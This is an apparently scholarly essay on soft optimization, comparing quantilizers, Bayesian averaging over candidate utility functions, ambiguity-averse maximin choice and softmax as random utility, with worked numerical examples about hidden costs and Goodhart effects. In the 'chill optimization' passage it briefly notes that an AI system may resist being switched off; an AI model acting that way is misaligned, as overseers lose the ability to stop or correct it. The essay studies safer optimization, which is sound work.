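The agent could also give each candidate utility function a probability of being the true one and maximize the weighted average. Abram Demski once claimed that Bayesian reasoning beats regressional Goodhart, but he withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). He asks why optimizing an average of several roughly correct utility functions should be safe if optimizing one of them is dangerous. The average may be closer to the truth and so withstand more optimization, but he sees this as a difference of degree.

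Demski argues that calibration is what matters for regressional Goodhart. An agent is calibrated if no systematic adjustment up or down would improve its estimates. Bayesian agents aren't guaranteed to be calibrated. The usual guarantees require realizability, the assumption that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true, and the world is far more complicated than any hypothesis an agent could hold. Even a method that is certain to become calibrated eventually may be wrong about extreme cases, which the agent has rarely encountered.

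Giving the true utility function a substantial probability may not protect it either. Suppose three candidate utility functions, each scoring plans from 0 to 10, have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the first is the true one. One plan scores 0 on the true function and 10 on each of the others, for a probability-weighted average of 6. Another scores 10 on the true function and 2 on each of the others, for an average of 5.2. The agent chooses the plan with the higher average, which scores 0 on the true function. In general, the true function needs a probability above 1/2 to guarantee that the chosen plan scores above 0 on it.

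Stuart Armstrong, whose claim Demski was answering, replied that this holds only if the true utility is roughly proportional to the resources devoted to it. If the utility falls steeply when some key ingredient runs out, the agent has a strong reason to preserve that ingredient. Demski countered that uncertainty alone gives no such reason. An agent that thinks paperclips and staples are equally likely to be the right thing to make will make whichever takes fewer resources, unless some object serves well as both.

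Neth's happiness-and-beauty example supports Armstrong. In it, each extra unit of happiness takes twice as much to produce as the one before. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that beauty matters as much as happiness and a 50% chance that it doesn't matter at all. The agent maximizes x + y/2, where x is happiness and y is beauty, and ends at x ≈ 3.74 and y ≈ 2.74. The total true value is 6.47. The maximum possible is 6.64, and an agent that maximizes happiness alone reaches 4.25. Even an agent that gave beauty only a 10% chance of mattering would reach 5.05.

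So the probabilities can be quite wrong without doing much harm, as long as beauty is among the possibilities and the agent can tell how its actions affect it. If nobody included beauty, it gets a probability of zero, and the agent sacrifices all of it just as the proxy maximizer does. Demski's worry about realizability seems strongest here, because weighting the candidates carefully can't make up for a missing one.

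### Setting q from a generalization bound

Demski likes that a quantilizer can safely optimize harder as the designer becomes more certain about the utility function. Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, tries to make that relationship exact. He objects to choosing q from a limit on cost, because designers know neither the cost function nor what the limit should be. He starts instead from a generalization bound, which limits a learned model's average error on new cases like those it learned from.

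In Gillen's set-up, the agent has learned a probability distribution over utility functions. The bound guarantees that, averaged over policies drawn from γ, this distribution gives reasonably high probability density to the true utility function. The agent considers every utility function consistent with the bound and chooses the policy whose worst case across them is best. A tighter bound rules out more utility functions, so the agent can optimize harder.

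The best policy is often a quantilizer, but sometimes it also drops the very top of the ranking, where the utility estimates are too noisy. A plain quantilizer can't do this. So Gillen's method keeps some of shrinkage's ability to distinguish reliable scores from unreliable ones, without requiring the designer to trust the learned distribution completely.

The designer can estimate such a bound by testing the model on data held back from training. Judging a sample of actions from γ can put an upper bound on k in the same way. If no action's hidden cost can exceed 100, and none of 300 sampled actions has a hidden cost, the designer can be 95% confident that k is at most 1. If a hidden cost could be as high as 10,000, reaching the same bound with the same confidence would take about 30,000 samples. Bounds derived from theory can be very loose. Gillen cites one that limits a handwriting classifier's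 error to about 16%, when its actual error is about 1.8%.

Such a bound is easier to get than a good prior because it concerns the average under γ, while shrinkage requires knowing how reliable the particular top scores are. But the bound provides almost no information about situations that never arise in the training data. Gillen accepts that the agent must then rely on prior assumptions about how similar the new situation is to familiar ones. He also admits that his method severely limits what an agent can do until its knowledge of human values is very good, which would tempt people to bypass it.

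One commenter observed that almost any way of restraining an optimizer is the best response to some worst-case problem, so the key question is whether the designer's ignorance takes the form Gillen assumes.

### Revising the proxy along the way

Neth thinks that anyone applying decision theory faces a dilemma. A utility function broad enough to include everything we care about is too complicated to write down, while one narrow enough to use is liable to fail as a proxy. He argues that learning someone's preferences doesn't avoid the problem, because it seems no easier than constructing a proxy. Finding the true utility function is sometimes worth the effort. In the happiness-and-beauty example, maximizing happiness alone loses about 2.4 points of true value, so finding and maximizing the true function is better if the search loses less than that.

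When Bayesian correction is impractical or impossible, Neth suggests "chill optimization." The designer maximizes the best available proxy, stops when true value starts to fall, and then looks for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether true value is rising or falling. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that an agent can avoid the fall by stopping early if it knows an upper limit on how far the proxy is from the true reward, though stopping early can forgo some true reward.

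Neth acknowledges that even the direction of change may be hard to detect. The harm may come late or have another cause, and an AI system may resist being switched off. The strategy also works only if harm builds up gradually. An agent choosing once among the 100 actions can't stop halfway through action 100, so the designer has to decide beforehand how much to trust that action's score.

### What to check before preferring shrinkage

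Someone judging a randomizing agent should first check whether the proposed prior distinguishes between actions. If every score is equally reliable under the prior, shrinkage will usually lead to the same action as maximizing U, and so offers no protection against a bad proxy.

If the prior does distinguish between actions, the evidence for it should include actions like the one it favors, because a thousand accurate scores for ordinary actions are weak evidence about a very unusual one. The judge should also ask what could matter to the designer but is missing from every candidate utility function, since the prior gives no weight to anything its author overlooked.

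It also helps to recompute the recommendation under heavier tails, errors that depend on the true value, and any other prior the designer takes seriously. If one action beats the soft optimizer under all of these priors, as action 99 does under the two in the table, the soft optimizer is dominated across them and the designer should take that action. If no single action does, the case for shrinkage depends on how much more confident the designer is in one prior than in the others.

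## Whether the randomness is needed: ambiguity and worst-case choice

If the designer can name a high-scoring action that causes no hidden harm, the agent should always take that action rather than draw at random from the top actions. But if any of the top actions might cause hidden harm, and which ones cause it can't depend on the result of the draw, a random draw can guarantee a higher expected value than any fixed action, such as the 99th-percentile one.

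In the example with 100 actions, the 99th-percentile action is action 99. Suppose again that at most one action has a hidden cost of 100, so k = 1. The table shows how the best guarantee from a fixed action depends on how many actions might have that cost.

| Actions that might have the cost | Best fixed action | Its guarantee | Guarantee of the 0.14-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 100 | 99 | 99 | 86.36 |
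| 95 to 100 | 94 | 94 | 86.36 |
| 88 to 100 | 87 | 87 | 86.36 |
| 87 to 100 | 86 | 86 | 86.36 |
| Any of the 100 | 100 | 0 | 86.36 |

If only the top six actions are suspect, always taking action 94 dominates the quantilizer, which averages 93.5 even when no action has a hidden cost. If seven to 13 are suspect, the best safe action no longer dominates the quantilizer but still has the better guarantee. If 14 or more are suspect, the quantilizer has the better guarantee. So the 99th-percentile proposal suits a designer who distrusts only the most extreme scores.

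### Ellsberg's urns and Raiffa's coin

Economists have long argued about whether a coin toss can protect someone who doesn't know the probabilities. *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty* (Saito 2014) traces the argument to a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black balls. A second urn holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. A bet on a color pays 1 if a ball drawn from the urn is that color, and nothing otherwise.

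Many people don't mind which color they bet on, but would rather bet on the known urn. No single probability fits these choices. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on red must think red has less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn. By the same reasoning, they must think black has less than a 50% chance too, but the two chances have to add up to 100%. Economists use "ambiguity" for uncertainty in which the agent has no single probability distribution it trusts, and "ambiguity aversion" for a preference for bets with known probabilities.

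Howard Raiffa replied in the same year that a fair coin removes the problem. The bettor chooses the unknown urn, then bets on red if the coin lands heads and on black if it lands tails. If a share r of the balls is red, the chance of winning is 0.5r + 0.5(1 − r), which equals 0.5 for any r. The bettor therefore has no reason to prefer the known urn.

Raiffa's reply can be extended to show that an agent who doesn't randomize is sometimes dominated. Suppose the known urn gives only a 49% chance of winning, and someone still prefers it to the unknown urn. The coin toss would win 50% of the time whatever the unknown urn contains, so it dominates the bet this person chose.

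A quantilizer's random draw works in much the same way. The designer doesn't know the chance that action 100 has the hidden cost, but knows that the 0.14-quantilizer will take any given action with probability at most 1/14.

### Maximin expected utility

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a theory of preference in 1989 that allows for ambiguity aversion. The agent has a set C of probability distributions instead of just one, and values each action by its lowest expected utility across the set:

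value of a = min over P in C of Σ P(w) · U(a, w)

It then chooses the action with the highest value. If C contains only one distribution, this is ordinary expected utility.

Suppose an agent thinks that red's chance in the unknown urn is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. A bet on red is worth 0.3 to this agent, because red's chance might be that low. A bet on black is also worth 0.3, because red's chance might be as high as 0.7. Raiffa's coin toss wins half the time under every distribution in C, so it is worth 0.5. The agent therefore strictly prefers the toss to either bet, which an expected-utility maximizer would never do.

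This preference violates the independence axiom. The agent prefers a certain 0.35 to a bet on red. Now suppose a fair coin toss gives it a bet on black if heads, and either the certain 0.35 or the bet on red if tails. The gamble is worth 0.175 + 0.15 = 0.325 with the certain 0.35, but 0.5 with the bet on red. Mixing in the bet on black reverses the agent's preference because losses on one color offset gains on the other.

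Gilboa and Schmeidler keep a weaker form of independence that applies only when the agent mixes in a constant payoff, which can't offset variation in another act's payoffs. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which an agent that is indifferent between two acts likes an even mixture of them at least as much as either.

The quantilizer's guarantee is a maximin expected utility. The states are the 101 possibilities for the hidden cost, and C contains every probability distribution over them. The 0.14-quantilizer guarantees an expected utility of 86.36, compared with 0 for the best single action. Someone who accepts Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory can therefore prefer the quantilizer to every fixed action without making a mistake.

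But this C is extremely cautious, since it includes the belief that action 100 certainly has the cost. If the designer could be sure that the probability of the cost was at most 13%, always taking action 100 would have an expected true value of at least 87, which is higher than the quantilizer's guarantee. So even a designer who can't settle on one prior may not need the randomness, if they can put a modest limit on the probability of the worst possibility.

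### Whether the cost can respond to the draw

The guarantee of 86.36 assumes that the same hidden costs apply whichever action the agent draws. The calculation averages over the draw and then looks for the worst cost function:

min over c of Σ π(a) · (U(a) − c(a))

If the cost can depend on the action drawn, each action has its own worst case, and the average comes afterwards:

Σ π(a) · min over c of (U(a) − c(a))

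Whichever action the agent draws could now lose 100 points. The 0.14-quantilizer has an average proxy score of 93.5, so it guarantees only −6.5.

| Policy | Guarantee if the cost can't respond to the draw | Guarantee if it can |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 85.5 | −4.5 |
| 0.14-quantilizer | 86.36 | −6.5 |
| Imitation | 49.5 | −49.5 |

In the last column, a policy's guarantee is a weighted average of the guarantees of its actions. So the proof that randomizing can't raise expected utility applies again, and the maximizer has the best guarantee.

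However, a cost that follows the draw is hard to reconcile with k = 1. If the cost followed people's choices too, someone acting according to γ would lose 100 points every time, not 1 on average. So the cost must follow the agent's choices but not people's. This could happen if a rival trader saw the agent's orders and moved the market against them. But many hidden costs don't depend on how the action was chosen. If a drug has a side effect that the score leaves out, for example, choosing the drug at random doesn't change that.

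The order of events matters only if it allows this kind of dependence. Suppose a rival fills Ellsberg's unknown urn after the coin has landed. If the rival can see the coin, they can fill the urn with only the color the bettor has to bet against, so the bettor never wins. If the rival has no clue to how the coin landed, the bettor still wins half the time.

### Competing accounts of the coin toss

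Economists disagree about whether an ambiguity-averse agent should regard the coin toss as removing the ambiguity. According to Saito, Raiffa simply assumed that it should. The toss gives the agent a 50% chance of winning whichever color of ball is drawn. But it also leaves the agent with an ambiguous bet whichever way the coin lands, on red after heads and on black after tails. If each bet is worth 0.3, the toss evaluated this way is worth only 0.3. Saito considers both ways of evaluating the toss legitimate.

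Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, develop the second view. They consider a bet that pays $10 if a coin lands heads and a ball is red, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is black. The bet can be seen as using a coin to choose between two ambiguous bets, or as using an ambiguous ball to choose between two ordinary coin bets. Someone who dislikes ambiguity might object to bringing in the ball. If the coin resolves first, the agent still faces the unknown urn, and in their theory the bet is as ambiguous as a bet on one color. They think the two orders, coin first and ball first, are equally plausible in general.

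Whether an agent prefers to randomize can depend on an easily overlooked choice of mathematical framework. Eichberger and Kelsey (1996), in *Uncertainty aversion and preference for randomisation*, compare two frameworks for agents with non-additive beliefs, where the weights given to events needn't add up like probabilities. In Anscombe and Aumann's framework, an action leads to a lottery in each state, so a coin used to randomize is in effect tossed after the state is determined. These agents may then strictly prefer to randomize. In a framework like Savage's, the coin's result is part of the state, and the agents are indifferent to randomizing unless they strictly prefer one randomizing device to another with the same probabilities.

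A 2001 result by Peter Klibanoff helps explain the indifference. As Dominiak and Schnedler (2009) describe it in *Attitudes towards Uncertainty and Randomization*, an agent with the same kind of beliefs in a Savage-style framework can't be ambiguity-averse if the coin is statistically independent of the urn. An ambiguity-averse agent that sees no benefit in the toss must therefore suspect some link between the coin and the urn.

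This seems to favor Raiffa when the coin is clearly independent of the ball. If the coin is also fair, the toss wins half the time, however the agent thinks about it. The second view is right when the two may be connected, and it may describe how people feel even when there is no connection.

In Saito's own model, a parameter δ between 0 and 1 represents how far the agent believes that its randomizing removes the ambiguity. The agent values a random choice at δ times its value on the first view plus (1 − δ) times its value on the second. If red's chance is between 0.3 and 0.7 and δ = 0.5, Raiffa's toss is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.4, and the agent would give up 0.1 to bet on the known urn instead. It would give up 0.2 if the experimenter chose the color, because it would then have nothing to randomize. As Saito notes, Ellsberg himself had pointed out that his questions never let people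 choose both the urn and the color freely.

The same formula applies to the 100 actions if δ is the designer's confidence that the hidden cost can't respond to the draw. A quantilizer that uses the top n actions is then worth

(201 − n)/2 − 100δ/n − 100(1 − δ)

The last term is the same for every n, so lowering δ has the same effect on the best q as lowering k. At δ = 0.5, the best quantilizer draws from the top ten actions and is worth 40.5, while the maximizer is still worth 0. The 0.14-quantilizer beats the maximizer whenever δ is above 0.07, and drawing evenly between actions 99 and 100 does so whenever δ is above 0.01. So, in this example, even a small chance that the cost can't respond justifies some randomness.

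Ambiguity may also be partly settled before the agent moves. In the model in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Ke and Zhang 2020), nature first picks a scenario, which is a set of probability distributions. After the agent moves, nature picks one distribution from that set. Suppose red's chance is between 0.2 and 0.4 in one scenario and between 0.6 and 0.8 in the other. A bet on either color might win only 20% of the time. If the agent instead chooses between the bets with a fair coin toss, then in the first scenario it wins at least 20% of the time when the toss selects red and at least 60% when it selects black, for an average of at least 40%. The second scenario gives the same average with the colors reversed. The toss therefore protects the agent from not knowing the scenario, but not from the ambiguity within it.

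An agent can prefer a mixture even without ambiguity about the state of the world. Loseto and Lucia (2023), in *Deliberate Randomization under Risk*, study an agent that has a single belief about the states but several utility functions, and judges each option by whichever function rates it lowest. Suppose one function gives job A a value of 8 and job B a value of 2, while the other does the reverse. Either job alone has a lowest value of 2, but choosing by a fair coin toss has an expected value of 5 under both functions. A designer with several candidates for the true utility function is in a similar position.

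Loseto and Lucia prove that an agent with two utility functions never needs to mix more than two actions. By the same reasoning, a designer with n candidates for V never needs to mix more than n actions in the maximin case. So a designer with only two or three candidates doesn't need to draw from 14 actions. Even with several candidates, a single action that scores highly on all of them may be better than any mixture.

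### Acting on the draw

A random policy's guarantee applies to the policy as a whole, not to each action it might select. Suppose the 0.14-quantilizer draws action 93. Its score is 93 and it might have a hidden cost of 100, so its worst case is −7. If the agent now reapplies the maximin rule, it will prefer to draw again, because a new draw guarantees 86.36. But the next action will also have a poor worst case, so the agent may keep drawing and never act. If it couldn't draw again, it would switch to action 100, whose worst case is 0.

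Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, distinguishes the agent's position before a coin toss from its position afterward. Randomizing before the state is realized can hedge against ambiguity as seen before the toss, but the agent may face the ambiguity again once the coin has landed. His later paper lists commitment as a separate problem for Raiffa. If the coin lands tails and calls for a bet on black, someone who slightly prefers betting on red may not go through with it.

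This weakness makes the agent exploitable. A trader could charge it 1 point for each new draw, and it would accept, because a new draw seems to raise its guarantee by over 85 points. After ten new draws, it has lost 10 points and has the same chance of holding each of the top 14 actions as it had after the original draw. Acting on the original draw would have left it 10 points better off on average under every possible cost function.

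One remedy is for the agent to judge the whole policy before the draw and then carry out whatever it draws, as McClennen's resolute chooser does. Another is to hold the least favorable belief about the hidden cost throughout. The top 14 actions are tied under that belief, so an agent that draws action 93 has no reason to draw again. The tie also gives it no reason to randomize in the first place, and that reason comes instead from the worst-case guarantee.

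Saito summarizes two results consistent with this. Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey show that a dynamically consistent agent, one that carries out its own plans, has no preference for randomization. Christoph Kuzmics shows that an agent behaves as if it were neutral toward ambiguity if it can randomize in its mind, can commit to the result, and believes that randomizing removes the ambiguity. An agent that meets these conditions can therefore be hard to tell apart from an expected-utility maximizer with some particular belief.

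A quantilizer avoids this problem by design, because it draws an action and takes it without comparing worst cases. The people in charge of it could bring the problem back. Suppose they see each action before the agent takes it, and ask for a new draw whenever the score is below 95. The agent then takes one of the top six actions with equal probability, and the guarantee falls from 86.36 to 80.83. If they keep asking for new draws until they get action 100, they have turned the quantilizer into a maximizer. They can reject a draw without harm if they have good evidence of a hidden cost, but not just because its score is low, since that defeats the purpose of drawing at random.

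### What people do

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory of ambiguity aversion suggests that people who dislike betting on an urn with an unknown ratio of colors should welcome a coin toss to choose their color. Dominiak and Schnedler tested this with 90 people in Mannheim in 2008. They used two urns, each holding 20 balls that were white or yellow. One urn had equal numbers of each color, and the other had an unknown ratio. Subjects priced tickets that paid 100 units of an experimental currency if a ball of a stated color was drawn. They also priced a "chameleon ticket," whose color on the unknown urn depended on the toss of a coin volunteered by one of the subjects.

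For each ticket, subjects made 20 choices between the ticket and a certain payment, which ranged from 2.5 to 97.5 units. The experimenters paid out on every choice. Many experiments save money by paying for one choice at random, but that random selection could serve as Raiffa's coin. *Randomize at your own Risk* (Baillon, Halevy and Li, 2022) examines this problem. The selection hedges the ambiguity completely only if the uncertainty resolves before the selection is made and subjects treat their separate choices as one combined decision.

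Two of the 90 subjects made intransitive choices, which left 88. The theory's prediction is clearest for the 53 who valued the two colors on the unknown urn equally.

| Attitude to the coin toss | Ambiguity-averse | Neutral to ambiguity | Ambiguity-loving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valued it above a fixed color | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Valued it the same | 17 | 12 | 2 |
| Valued it below a fixed color | 12 | 2 | 1 |

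Only six of the 35 ambiguity-averse subjects preferred the coin toss, and 12 disliked it. The numbers are small, and Dominiak and Schnedler couldn't reject the hypothesis that attitudes to ambiguity and to the coin toss are unrelated. The pattern was similar in the full sample of 88, where ten of the 48 ambiguity-averse subjects preferred the toss and 14 disliked it.

The subjects who disliked the toss are puzzling because they valued the two colors equally but wanted to know which one they had. Dominiak and Schnedler suggest that they may have valued knowing their color for its own sake, disliked complicated bets, or resented losing control to a coin. The ticket's description also mentioned the coin first, which may have led subjects to imagine holding an ambiguous bet after the toss.

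In other experiments, people do choose to randomize. Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva asked subjects the same question several times, and *Preferences for Randomization and Anticipated Utility* (Hashidate 2018) reports that the subjects deliberately varied their answers. According to Loseto and Lucia, the subjects' main motives were hedging and diversification, and neither bounded rationality nor randomly changing preferences could explain the results. Agranov and Ortoleva later found that questions on which people want to randomize are common. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney let people choose their own mixtures of lotteries. Subjects left about 10% to 15% of the questions unanswered. About half of the answers they gave put all the weight on one lottery, and the rest were mixtures.

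Simone Cerreia-Vioglio and co-authors model such behavior as deliberate randomization, building on cautious expected utility. The agent has several utility functions, perhaps because it is unsure of its future tastes or of how much risk to accept. For each lottery, it works out the certain sum that would be equally good under each function, and values the lottery at the lowest of these sums. A mixture of two lotteries can be worth more than either one if different functions give the lowest sum for each. Hashidate notes that in this model the same person may want to randomize when choosing from one menu and avoid randomizing when choosing from another.

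These findings are evidence against expected utility as a description of human choice, at least when someone strictly prefers a mixture to everything in it. They are weaker evidence about what is rational. In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang conclude from their experiments that subjects only partly understood the problem, so their choices didn't reflect their preferences alone. Further explanation of the decision moved choices toward those predicted by models of ambiguity aversion, and choices that change when the problem is explained better are poor evidence for or against an axiom.

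A dislike of coin tosses doesn't count against quantilizers either, because the guarantee of 86.36 follows from the assumptions about the hidden cost. A designer defending the randomness in a particular agent should therefore argue from those assumptions, explaining why no fixed action is safe enough, why nothing that causes the hidden cost can react to the draw, and why the agent will act on what it draws. If some fixed action is safe enough, it has at least as good a guarantee and may dominate the random policy. If whatever causes the cost can always react to the draw, randomizing can't improve on the best single action, even in the worst case.

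## Whether softmax choice can be read as maximizing a random utility

A softmax chooser behaves exactly like an agent that always takes its best action but whose utility function varies randomly between choices. Whether this answers the charge that softmax choosers are dominated depends on what the variation represents. If the agent's values change, each choice is the best one available at the time, but if the variation is error, the agent keeps taking actions that are worse by its own standards.

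### The random utility model

In a random utility model, the agent draws a utility function from some probability distribution on each occasion and takes the action that ranks highest. Louis Thurstone, a psychologist, introduced the idea in 1927, and economists such as Jacob Marschak and Daniel McFadden later developed it. The usual version gives each action a fixed utility plus random noise:

U(a) + ε(a)

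For example, a commuter cycles to work on 73% of days and takes the bus on the rest. She generally prefers cycling, but prefers the bus when it rains or when she is tired. Her choices look random to an economist who knows only how often she does each, although she chooses the option she prefers every morning. The noise in the model represents whatever affects her choice that the economist can't observe.

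In a random utility model, a person's choice depends only on how she ranks the options when she chooses. Economists therefore often describe the model as a probability distribution over rankings, as *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes* (2022) explains.

### How Gumbel noise produces softmax

Softmax choice results from noise with a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail above its peak than below it. Gumbel noise of scale β is at most x with probability exp(−e^(−x/β)).

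Suppose the agent starts with s(a) = U(a) + β ln γ(a) for each action, adds independent Gumbel noise of scale β, and takes the action with the highest total. Let

w(a) = e^(s(a)/β) = γ(a) · exp(U(a)/β)

and let W be the sum of w over all the actions. The total for action a is at most x when its noise is at most x − s(a), which has probability

exp(−w(a) · e^(−x/β))

Differentiating this gives the probability density of the total for a at x:

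(w(a)/β) · e^(−x/β) · exp(−w(a) · e^(−x/β))

For a to win with this total, all the other totals must be below x. The noise terms are independent, so the probability of that is the product of the other actions' probabilities, exp(−(W − w(a)) · e^(−x/β)). Multiplying the density by this probability gives

(w(a)/W) · (W/β) · e^(−x/β) · exp(−W · e^(−x/β))

Everything after w(a)/W is the density of the highest total, so it integrates to 1 over all x. Action a therefore has the highest total with probability w(a)/W, which is softmax choice. *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* (Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2015) credits this result to E. Holman and A. A. J. Marley.

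Suppose there are two options with utilities 1 and 0, β = 1, and γ gives them equal weight. The agent takes the better option with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%. It takes the worse one when that option's noise exceeds the other's by more than 1, which happens 27% of the time.

These frequencies don't prove that the noise is Gumbel. Normal noise with a standard deviation of about 1.15 on each option would also give 73% and 27%. Gumbel noise is convenient because it gives a simple formula for the choice probabilities with any number of options, whereas normal noise does not, as *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) points out.

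Unless γ is uniform, the agent's random utility includes the term β ln γ(a) in addition to U and noise. With β = 10, if one action is a tenth as likely as another under γ, this term lowers its random utility by about 23 points relative to the other. Anyone who interprets softmax as utility maximization must therefore accept that the agent values doing what people commonly do, or find another reason for the term.

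### What the choices must satisfy

Like a fixed utility function, a random utility model can fit any choices from a single menu. It does so by giving probability π(a) to utility functions that rank action a first. It can therefore fail only when it has to fit choices from several menus.

Softmax satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, a demanding condition that R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. It requires the ratio of two options' probabilities to be the same in every menu that contains both. Adding a third option to the example, with utility 0 and the same weight under γ as each of the other two, changes the probabilities to 58%, 21% and 21%. The agent is still 2.72 times as likely to take the best option as either of the others.

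Random utility models in general need only satisfy weaker conditions, such as regularity, which means that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one. This holds because an option that ranks first in a large menu also ranks first in any smaller menu that contains it. Quantilizers can violate regularity, so no random utility model can account for their choices across all menus.

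The Block–Marschak conditions extend this reasoning. For an option a in a menu A, they concern how often a ranks above everything else in A but below everything outside it. If choices maximize a random utility, this probability equals the probability of choosing a from A, minus the probability of choosing it from each menu with one more option, plus the probability of choosing it from each menu with two more, and so on. The result therefore can't be negative.

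Block and Marschak showed that every random utility model meets these conditions. Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the converse in 1978, as *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) recounts: if the choice probabilities from every menu satisfy all the conditions, some distribution over rankings reproduces those probabilities. Softmax satisfies the conditions because Gumbel noise gives every ranking a positive probability, and by a result in *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024), all the calculated quantities are then strictly positive.

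With only three options, regularity is enough. With four it isn't, as an example from Fudenberg and colleagues shows.

| Menu | Probability of choosing w |
|---|---|
| w, x | 19.1% |
| w, x, y | 17.7% |
| w, x, z | 17.7% |
| w, x, y, z | 16.1% |

Adding an option always lowers the probability of w, which is consistent with regularity. But adding y lowers it by 1.4 percentage points when z is absent and by 1.6 points when z is present. In a random utility model, y takes choices from w only when w would otherwise have won, and the presence of z can only make those occasions rarer. A random utility model could match these figures only if the probability that w ranks above x but below both y and z were −0.2%.

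A random utility model also allows choices that look cyclic on average. Suppose an agent is equally likely to rank three options a-b-c, b-c-a or c-a-b, from best to worst. It then chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a, each two-thirds of the time. A trader could sell the agent a series of swaps that leaves it with the option it started with. But if the agent's tastes really change between offers, it wants each swap at the time it pays. Softmax never produces such a cycle, because the option with the larger w is always the more likely choice.

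### Taste or error

In the example with utilities 1 and 0, suppose first that the noise is error, so the options are always worth 1 and 0 to the agent. Its expected utility is then 0.73 per choice, which is 0.27 less than if it always took the better option.

Now suppose the noise is real variation in what the agent values, with an average of zero for each option. The agent always takes whichever option is worth more to it at the time. When γ is uniform, so that the term β ln γ(a) is the same for every action and can be left out, its average utility is

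β ln Σ exp(U(a)/β)

If the noise is taste, an agent that chooses by softmax averages ln(e + 1), or 1.31, from the two options. An agent that always took the first option would average only 1, because it would miss the occasions when the second was worth more. Always taking the first option therefore loses 0.31 per choice if the noise is taste, although it gains 0.27 if the noise is error.

| Example | Softmax, if the noise is taste | Softmax, if the noise is error | Always taking the action with the highest U |
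|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, β = 1 | 1.31 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 100 actions, β = 10 | 123.5 | 90.5 | 100 |

The choice frequencies are the same whether the noise is taste or error, so we can't tell from them which it is. Someone who thinks the noise might be taste on some occasions and error on others would have to estimate how often each occurs. With the two options, replacing softmax with the fixed choice is better only if the noise is taste on fewer than about 46% of occasions.

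If the noise is taste, it is part of the state of the world. Softmax then takes the best action in every state, so no other policy does better in any of them. If the noise is error, always taking the first option statewise dominates softmax.

The content of the options can make one explanation more plausible. Suppose an agent that cares only about money chooses between a sure $1 and nothing, and 27% of the time it picks nothing. If its choices reflected taste, it would prefer nothing to a dollar 27% of the time. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) contrasts models that add noise to the value of each option with random expected utility, where the utility function itself varies. If every utility function the agent might draw assigns more utility to more money, a random expected utility agent never takes the smaller of two sure payments, even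 when they differ by a cent, but a softmax chooser sometimes does. So if an agent cares only about money and regularly picks options that pay less in every state, its noise is probably error.

Even if the agent's tastes really do vary, its designer may not value satisfying them. If the designer's true value is always U, the designer loses 0.27 per choice even though the agent gets what it wants.

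### Perturbed utility

Softmax also has a reading in which the agent's utility function stays fixed and the agent chooses its own probabilities. In what Fudenberg and colleagues call additive perturbed utility, the agent chooses π to maximize

Σ [U(a) · π(a) − c(π(a))]

Here c is a convex function of an action's probability, not the hidden cost from earlier sections. Because c is convex, each equal increase in an action's probability adds a larger penalty than the last, so the agent is penalized for concentrating its choices.

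If the best π gives every action a positive probability, slightly raising any action's probability must bring the same net gain. So U(a) minus the slope of c at π(a) is the same for every action. When c(p) = β p ln p, the slope is β(ln p + 1), so π(a) is proportional to exp(U(a)/β). Adding β ln γ(a) to the utility makes π(a) proportional to γ(a) exp(U(a)/β), the usual softmax formula, which also follows from a KL penalty.

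Other cost functions give different choice probabilities. With c(p) = p², an agent choosing between options with utilities 1 and 0 takes the better one 75% of the time. If the cost is halved, it always takes the better one, whereas independent Gumbel noise always leaves the worse option some chance. With c(p) = −ln p, the agent takes the better option 62% of the time, but favors it less strongly as the menu grows. With one option worth 1 and ten worth 0, it is only 1.1 times as likely to take the best option as any given one of the others, compared with 2.72 times under softmax.

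Softmax is both a perturbed utility model and a random utility model. The two classes are hard to tell apart on one fixed menu. *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (2026) cites Hofbauer and Sandholm's 2002 result that, when the utilities are known, maximizing a perturbed utility can reproduce the choices of any sufficiently regular model with additive noise.

Across menus, neither kind of model includes the other. The four-option table above comes from a perturbed utility with c(p) = −ln p, and no random utility model fits it. Fudenberg and colleagues give an example of the reverse, a random utility model with independent normal noise that no perturbed utility of this form fits. The first menu has two options worth about 1.13 and one worth 0, and the second has one worth 1.13 and six worth 0. Moving from the first menu to the second raises the probability of a given 1.13 option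 from 45.3% to 45.7% but lowers that of a given 0 option from 9.5% to 9.0%. Under a perturbed utility of this form, the probabilities of options that appear in both menus cannot move in opposite directions.

The two models also give different reasons for randomizing. A random-utility maximizer prefers a particular action on each occasion, whereas a perturbed-utility maximizer prefers its mixture to any single action. This preference for mixing violates the independence axiom if the perturbation is part of what the agent values. The perturbed-utility maximizer loses nothing by its own objective, but it loses 0.27 in expected U per choice.

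One defense of the perturbation treats it as caution about U. Suppose each action is really worth U(a) + ε(a), where the agent doesn't know ε(a). An imaginary adversary chooses each ε(a) to make the agent's result as bad as possible, but faces a larger penalty the lower it sets them. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that choosing probabilities against such an adversary is equivalent to maximizing a perturbed utility. For softmax, the penalty for each action is β · e^(−ε(a)/β), and the adversary's best choice is ε(a) = −β ln π(a). In the two-option example, it adds 0.31 to the better option and 1.31 to the worse one, so both end up worth 1.31. The least favorable hidden cost makes the quantilizer's top actions tie in much the same way.

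So softmax, like quantilizing, can hedge against a mistaken score, but only if the adversary's exponential cost describes the designer's actual doubts about U. The quantilizer better fits a designer who believes only that hidden costs average at most k under γ.

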